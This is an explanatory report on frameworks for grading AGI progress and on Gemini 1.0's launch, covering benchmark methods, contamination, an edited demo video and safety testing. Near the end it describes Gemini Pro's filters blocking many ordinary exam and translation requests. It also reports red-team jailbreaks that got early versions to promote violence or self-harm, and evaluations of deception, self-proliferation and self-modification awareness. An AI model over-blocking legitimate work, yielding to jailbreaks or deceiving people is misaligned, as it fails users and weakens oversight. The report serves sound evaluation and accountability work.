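They cap each result at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one extreme score does not swamp the rest. The "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of the capped results across *N* tasks, where z̄ is their average:

J = √[(1/N) Σ(z_i − z̄)²]

A model that is equally far above people at everything has an index of zero, as does one that is equally far below.

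Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on a 2025 mathematics contest. The human average was 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so the model's z-score was 1.99. On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, a z-score of −1.02. Assuming that human scores follow a bell curve, the model was in about the top 3% in mathematics and the bottom 16% on the puzzles. Its index was 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro the index fell to 0.91, mainly because its puzzle score rose to 75%. The newer model was stronger and more even, at least on these two tasks. The figures are meant only to illustrate the method, and the human comparison group for the mathematics contest consists of experts.

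Under this approach, the AGI level gives the minimum of a system's general abilities, and the profile shows which abilities exceed it. This answers much of the objection, provided that people publish and read the profile. It also makes the level a weaker guide to a system's consequences. In 2023, "Levels of AGI" predicted that Competent AGI might bring rapid social change. Morris, Altman and colleagues now think that systems that are strong enough in the right abilities could transform parts of society before they reach AGI.

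### Revisions and a new framework

The version of the 2023 paper dated 5 January 2024 lists Gemini, which Google had launched a month earlier, under Emerging AGI but gives no scores for it. In July 2024 the International Conference on Machine Learning published the work as Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), *Position*. The new title marks it as a position paper, a category for arguments rather than new results.

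In April 2025 Google DeepMind published a technical paper on AGI safety that planned for Level 4 systems and called them "Exceptional" instead of "Virtuoso". Morris and colleagues adopted that name in their revision of 24 September 2025 but kept the threshold at the 99th percentile. The company's use of the term "AGI" varied. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which announced the safety paper, defined AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, a far lower bar than the 99th percentile.

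Other researchers tried to supply the missing task list. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio co-wrote with more than 20 others, gives a percentage score across ten equally weighted cognitive abilities. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the individual scores behind those totals as highly uneven, with a critical weakness in long-term memory. A total is easy to track, but unlike a minimum standard, it lets a strength in one area offset a weakness in another.

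Google DeepMind's own attempt, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), followed on 16 March 2026. Its co-authors include Morris, Legg and Allan Dafoe, all of whom co-wrote the 2023 paper. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 450*, described it as a follow-up to the levels. The paper divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

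Their procedure has three stages:

1. Testers give the AI system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, and an independent party should check both tasks and results.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same tools.
3. The testers work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty, and publish the ten results as a profile.

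This fills some of the gaps in the 2023 paper by outlining what to test. The share of tasks a system must pass also matters much less, because a score below the human median on even one faculty counts as a significant weakness. If the ten tasks in the invented example stood for the ten faculties, the system would have significant weaknesses despite its seven passes.

The comparison group, however, has changed from adults skilled at each task to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The median of this sample will often be easier to beat, especially on specialist work, so a system that scores above it on all ten faculties would not necessarily be Competent AGI in the 2023 sense.

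Burnell and colleagues did not rate any real system, and their sample profiles are hypothetical. They found large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and were working with academics to build new tests. They conceded that researchers had yet to show how each faculty relates to performance on practical tasks.

### How the systems of 2026 rate

The "not yet achieved" entries date from November 2023. The September 2025 revision kept them, but it predates every model released in 2026. The clearest later statement from any of the original authors is in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026), which Legg and Dafoe co-wrote. *From AGI to ASI* uses "AGI" to mean Competent AGI and describes current models as already superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". It does not test this against a benchmark.

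Todd gave the same rating to the models of early 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6. He judged them worse than almost all humans at managing projects longer than a couple of days, navigating visually, handling people who try to cheat them, and learning from experience over long periods. Such lists go out of date quickly. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that ARC-AGI-3, the latest in a series of tests that are easy for people and had been hard for AI, went from unsolvable to solved in six months.

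The consultancy Forrester concludes that "competent AGI" is here, but it uses its own scale. Its competent stage requires a system to work effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. Such a system could count as narrow on the 2023 scale.

Google DeepMind's leaders have also used other definitions. On Google DeepMind's podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg set out a simpler progression from minimal AGI to full AGI and then superintelligence. He defined minimal AGI as AI that can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, and gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

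Demis Hassabis has a stricter standard for AGI. In October 2026 he defined it as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind and predicted it would arrive in two to three years, down from three to five earlier in the year, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). He has also proposed testing whether an AI given only the scientific knowledge from before 1901 can derive Einstein's discoveries of 1905, as 程 (2026) describes in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. Almost every skilled adult would fail that test, so Hassabis could be right that AGI is years away even if a system had already reached Competent AGI.

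Genewein and colleagues place the best general systems of mid-2026 at the same level as ChatGPT in 2023. Yet they also credit recent AI systems with a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the conversion of a 500,000-line program to another language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. The flaws were found autonomously, whereas "Levels of AGI" predicted that full autonomy would become likely only at Level 4, though it allowed that uneven abilities could permit more autonomy on particular tasks. A level that includes both the 2023 chatbots and these systems is too broad to show much of the progress between them.

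## Gemini 1.0: benchmark scores and safety testing at launch

Google announced Gemini 1.0 on 6 December 2023, five weeks after the Bletchley summit. The models came in three sizes. Ultra was the largest, Pro was less capable but faster and cheaper to run, and Nano was small enough to run on a phone.

Earlier multimodal systems typically joined components trained separately for each kind of data. Google trained Gemini on text, images, audio and video together from the start, and expected this to help with problems that mix them. In one example, the model read a photograph of a student's handwritten physics answer, found the incorrect step and worked out the correct solution.

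According to *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023), the three sizes would reach the public at different times. The Bard chatbot began using Pro that day, in English, in more than 170 countries and territories, and developers could use Pro from 13 December. Nano went onto the Pixel 8 Pro phone, where it summarised recordings. Most of the scores Google advertised were for Ultra, which the public could not use until early 2024. Google was still finishing Ultra's safety checks, which included red teaming by outsiders, and training the model further on human feedback.

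### The claim of 30 best results out of 32

In *Gemini*, the technical report released that day, Google claimed that Ultra had set new best results on 30 of 32 benchmarks: 10 of 12 for text and reasoning, all nine for images, all six for video and all five for speech. But Google states later in the report that it had not yet tested Ultra on audio. The speech results came from Pro, so Ultra itself led on 25 of 27 benchmarks.

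Gemini Pro's error rate on FLEURS, a multilingual speech benchmark, also depended on whether Google had trained the model on the benchmark's own training set. With that data, the rate was 7.6%. Without it, the rate was 15.8%, which was better than OpenAI's Whisper (17.6%) but worse than Google's older speech model, USM (11.8%).

Several of Ultra's leads over GPT-4 on text were narrow. It scored 53.2% to GPT-4's 52.9% on a set of competition mathematics problems, and 83.6% to 83.1% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Its lead was larger on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs, at 74.4% to 67.0%.

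### How Ultra reached 90% on MMLU

Google gave the most prominence to MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, including law, medicine and physics. The benchmark's creators had estimated that human experts would score 89.8%. Ultra scored 90.04%, and Google announced it as the first model to outperform human experts on the test. The difference of 0.24 percentage points equals about 34 of the test's 14,042 questions.

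The usual way to run MMLU is to show the model five solved examples and record one answer to each new question. Measured like this, Ultra scored 83.7% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. For the higher figure, Google used a method of its own:

1. The model answers the same question 32 times, each time writing out its reasoning first (a "chain of thought").
2. If enough of the 32 answers agree, the most common one counts.
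3. If too few agree, all 32 are dropped. The model's single most likely answer, given without written reasoning, counts instead.

Google set the required level of agreement separately for each model, using questions kept apart from the test.

Suppose a model answers B 20 times, C seven times and D five times, so B has 62.5% of the answers. If the threshold is 60%, the model gives B. If it is 70%, the model falls back on its immediate answer, which might be C. A plain majority vote would choose B in both cases. The fallback helps a model whose written reasoning tends to be wrong on questions where its answers vary widely.

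Google's appendix and main results together allow a comparison of four procedures:

| Procedure | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% (OpenAI's figure) |
| Single most likely answer, in Google's comparison | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Plain vote among 32 reasoned answers | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| Vote with fallback | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Ultra leads only in the last row. GPT-4 gained about three points from voting and nothing more from the fallback, whereas Ultra gained one point from voting and another five from the fallback. Google applied the method to both models and published the less flattering figures, so a careful reader could see all this in December 2023. But the headline result comes from the only one of the four procedures that favoured Ultra, and that procedure needs more than 30 times as many answers as ordinary use. The result is fair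 evidence of what Ultra could do with extra computing power, but it gives little reason to think that someone asking a question once would get a better answer from Ultra than from GPT-4.

A similar choice explains why Google published two scores for Ultra on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images. The announcement gave 59.4%, for a single attempt, and the technical report led with 62.4%, for a majority vote among 32 attempts. Both scores were higher than the previous record.

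In his newsletter, thezvi, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was sarcastic about a score just above the human one, and noted that clever prompting could raise GPT-4's score to 89%. He averaged the text benchmarks for which GPT-3.5 also had a score and got 80.1 for Ultra and 79.05 for GPT-4. The average is rough because it mixes different kinds of score, but "near tie" describes the text results better than "30 of 32". Google DeepMind researchers soon listed Gemini as Emerging AGI, the same level as ChatGPT.

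### What a hundred training steps did to a benchmark

A model can score well on a test from memory if the test's questions were in its training data, a problem known as contamination. Google searched Gemini's training data for leaked test material and withheld its results on one benchmark, LAMBADA, because of what it found.

Google also ran an experiment on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense on which Ultra had scored 87.8% to GPT-4's 95.3%. It trained the Gemini models for a hundred more steps on web extracts that corresponded to HellaSwag's training set and that it had kept out of the original training. Ultra's score rose to 96.0%, and Pro's rose from 84.7% to 89.6%. The earlier and later scores are not exactly comparable, because the earlier prompts included ten solved examples and the later ones included one. Google measured GPT-4 at 92.3% with one example.

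So a very small amount of extra training turned a clear defeat into a win. Mowshowitz took this as a strong hint that contamination explained GPT-4's score. The experiment shows that contamination could have explained it, but Google did not examine GPT-4's training data and so could not show that it did. The same doubt applies to any benchmark whose questions have been online for years, including some that Gemini won. Google therefore added newer tests that were less likely to have leaked. Ultra's lead on these was small: 74.4 to 73.8 in translation, 74.9% to 73.9% in writing Python code, and 32% to 30% on 150 recent competition mathematics questions.

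### An outside test of Gemini Pro

Between 11 and 22 December, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the company BerriAI tested Gemini Pro, which was already public, against three rival models. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (Akter, Yu and colleagues, 2023) covers ten datasets and uses identical prompts for every model. The researchers published their code and results. They could not check Ultra's scores because that model was not yet public.

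Google had reported that Pro outperformed GPT-3.5. Akter and colleagues found it slightly worse than the current version, GPT-3.5 Turbo, on every English-language task:

| Test | Gemini Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five examples | 65.22 | 67.75 |
| Hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 67.53 | 71.02 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.42 | 78.01 |
| Writing Python code (HumanEval) | 59.76 | 74.39 |
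| Tasks on websites (WebArena) | 7.12 | 8.87 |

The coding result differs most from Google's account. Google had listed Pro at 67.7% on HumanEval and GPT-3.5 at 48.1%. OpenAI had updated GPT-3.5 since that older figure, which probably explains much of the reversal and makes Google's comparison of little use to someone choosing between the two models in December 2023. Akter and colleagues also measured a lower MMLU score for Pro than Google's 71.8%, which they attributed to differences in prompts. They had consulted the Gemini team and adopted its recommended prompts where these helped every model.

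They also looked for reasons behind the scores. On MMLU, Pro chose the last option, D, far too often, perhaps because Google had given it little training on multiple-choice questions. In puzzles about friends who swap books, it lost track of who had which book. It did better at translation, scoring 53.31 to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 52.43 where it gave an answer. But it blocked many requests, and across all the languages tested it scored 21.68, compared with 40.00 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

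The researchers had switched off Pro's adjustable safety filters for the main results, so those results do not measure the product most people get. With the filters on, the model responded to only 28% of MMLU's questions on human sexuality. Such a filter reduces some risks, but blocking exam questions makes the model less useful.

### The demonstration video

Google also released a video, "Hands on with Gemini", in which the model appears to watch and reply aloud in real time as a person talks to it, draws, moves cups and plays with a rubber duck. The video had 1.6 million views when the BBC published *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*. Google confirmed to the BBC that staff had given the model still images from the footage and typed prompts. The video's description disclosed that Google had sped up the responses, but not that the model had received images and text instead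 of live video and speech.

The editing also hid how much help the model received. In the video, it seems to invent a game of guessing countries on a map. Chen (2023), a creative director at Google, published the prompts the same day in *How it's Made*. Staff had described the game's rules to the model and shown it examples of a right and a wrong guess. For the cup trick, they had given it a way to write down the ball's position and two worked examples before it handled a new swap correctly. Chen acknowledged that it sometimes failed when someone swapped two empty cups.

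Google replied that the video showed "real prompts and outputs from Gemini" and that it wanted to inspire developers. Robison (2023) reported in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* that Hsiao, a Google vice president, called the video "completely real" and said the company had shortened parts for brevity. This defence is true of the model's answers, but the video misled viewers about how the conversation took place. Chen's explanation was honest and prompt, but viewers had to leave the video to find it.

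In September 2024 Google agreed to unlist the video after an inquiry by the US advertising industry's self-regulator, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024). The video remained viewable beside the post explaining how Google had made it. The regulator did not rule on whether it was misleading.

### The safety record on launch day

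Pichai and Hassabis wrote that Gemini had the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any Google model so far, including new research on cyberattacks, persuasion and autonomy. The technical report contained few of the results. Google mentioned evaluations by outside partners as well as its own development and assurance evaluations. It listed biohazards, persuasion and cybersecurity as subjects of "ongoing" testing. The Responsibility and Safety Council had set targets in areas such as child safety, but Google did not publish the targets or say whether Gemini met them.

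The most concrete figures were for factual accuracy. Training aimed at factual answers cut the share of Pro's responses containing errors from 7.9% to 3.4% on a set of factual questions. Before this training, Pro never acknowledged when a question had no valid answer, such as one with a false premise. Afterward, it did so about 69% of the time. Google also reported that its safety training had fixed "a majority" of the harmful text responses it had identified in Pro, but gave no numbers.

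In a footnote, Google promised more detail before Ultra became generally available. That schedule was reasonable for Ultra, but Pro was released to Bard's users that same day. Google wrote in its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) that it had done adversarial testing before launching Gemini, and referred readers to the technical report for details, most of which had not yet been published.

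Mowshowitz was not much troubled by the thin safety section. He thought Google was right to concentrate on everyday harms, because Gemini was not breaking frightening new ground. He considered releasing Pro while holding back Ultra the biggest safety precaution, because it gave Google a huge trial with a model he judged harmless. He was wrong to say that Google was not calling this a safety precaution, since Pichai and Hassabis had explicitly linked the delay to safety checks. He worried more about Google's honesty, because he treats how a laboratory reports capabilities as a sign of how seriously it takes safety, and he saw Google twisting its benchmark results and faking a demonstration. This is a fair concern, because outsiders also depend on Google's word for most of the safety results.

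### What Google added later

The additional detail came in a revision of Google's *Gemini* (2023) that uses the Bard chatbot's new name, Gemini. Google renamed the chatbot in February 2024, when it also began selling access to Ultra as Gemini Advanced. In places the revision still refers to Ultra's release to developers as a future event. It is unclear whether Google published the new material before paying customers got the model.

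Google had trained the models to respond safely using text-only examples. This was ineffective when a harmful request combined text with an image, a finding directly relevant to the multimodal gap that Google DeepMind's researchers had described in October. The company therefore built separate training sets of such requests. Early tests with hostile images and questions had produced captions that broke Google's rules. The company reported "notable improvements" after the change, again without figures.

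Google tested for bias in text partly with Winogender and Winobias, the pronoun datasets that the October survey had criticised as general measures of bias. It reported that models now scored close to 99% on most such datasets and that it needed tests that went beyond binary gender. The Gemini models performed less well on images from poorer regions and from outside North America and Europe.

Google's red teams found that early versions of Gemini were vulnerable to simple jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Some complied with requests that promoted violence or self-harm. Google said it had mitigated this in later versions, though hostile testers still succeeded more often the harder they tried.

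A few outside groups also tested a version of Ultra from December 2023 over several weeks. Google chose the topics partly from the Bletchley Declaration, and the groups designed their own tests and wrote their own reports. They had "black-box" access, so they could send prompts and read answers but could not inspect the model's internal workings. Safety filters were on for most of the testing. The arrangement was consistent with the summit's voluntary agreement on testing, but Google did not name the groups or publish their findings.

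### Dangerous capabilities

The revision also summarised the dangerous capability evaluations, which covered all four areas that Google DeepMind had described to the UK government in October.

| Area | What Google tested | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Hacking exercises with access to a command line; finding flaws in code | Ultra solved various entry-level exercises; all models struggled with long ones and were poor at finding flaws |
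| Persuasion and deception | One-to-one conversations with human participants | Some participants were deceived or influenced; mixed overall |
| Self-proliferation | Tasks relevant to acquiring resources and self-improvement | Not close to succeeding on most tasks |
| Situational awareness | Whether a model would notice that it could alter the systems it ran on | Generally did not notice without hints |
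| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Experts graded answers on three of the subjects; over 360 closed questions on chemicals | Unlikely to provide information leading to catastrophic harm |

These summaries give no scores and no threshold for stopping a release. The promised paper, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* by Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, followed in March 2024, more than three months after Pro's launch. They found no strong dangerous capabilities in Gemini 1.0 but flagged early warning signs. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) called its tests the broadest such set published so far. They belong to the team responsible for those tests, so their assessment is not independent. Still, the full paper lets other researchers examine and reuse the tests, which they could not do from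 a row in a table.

### Tests of the model, its users and society

Nearly all of these tests fall into the first of the October framework's three layers, which examines the model itself. This includes tests in which people graded the model's answers, because those tests assessed the model rather than its effect on the graders.

The persuasion and deception studies are the clearest exception, since they measured how talking to the model affected people. Google also surveyed staff who tried Gemini Advanced, held 11 interview sessions about using it, and gathered feedback from 120 influential outside users, but it reported no findings from these exercises about harm, such as whether people trusted wrong answers.

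On societal impact, Google wrote that it had "considered" the environmental and economic effects of multimodal models and analysed how people might misuse them for surveillance. It published no measurements of these effects or of misuse. Some effects on society could not be observed before release, but the energy used to train Gemini could have been measured.

Gemini 1.0 had solved only beginners' hacking exercises. By late 2026 Google had reached Gemini 4, and AI systems could find security flaws in the Linux kernel. Google now assesses new frontier models against written danger levels before first deploying them externally, which it was only exploring when Gemini 1.0 came out.
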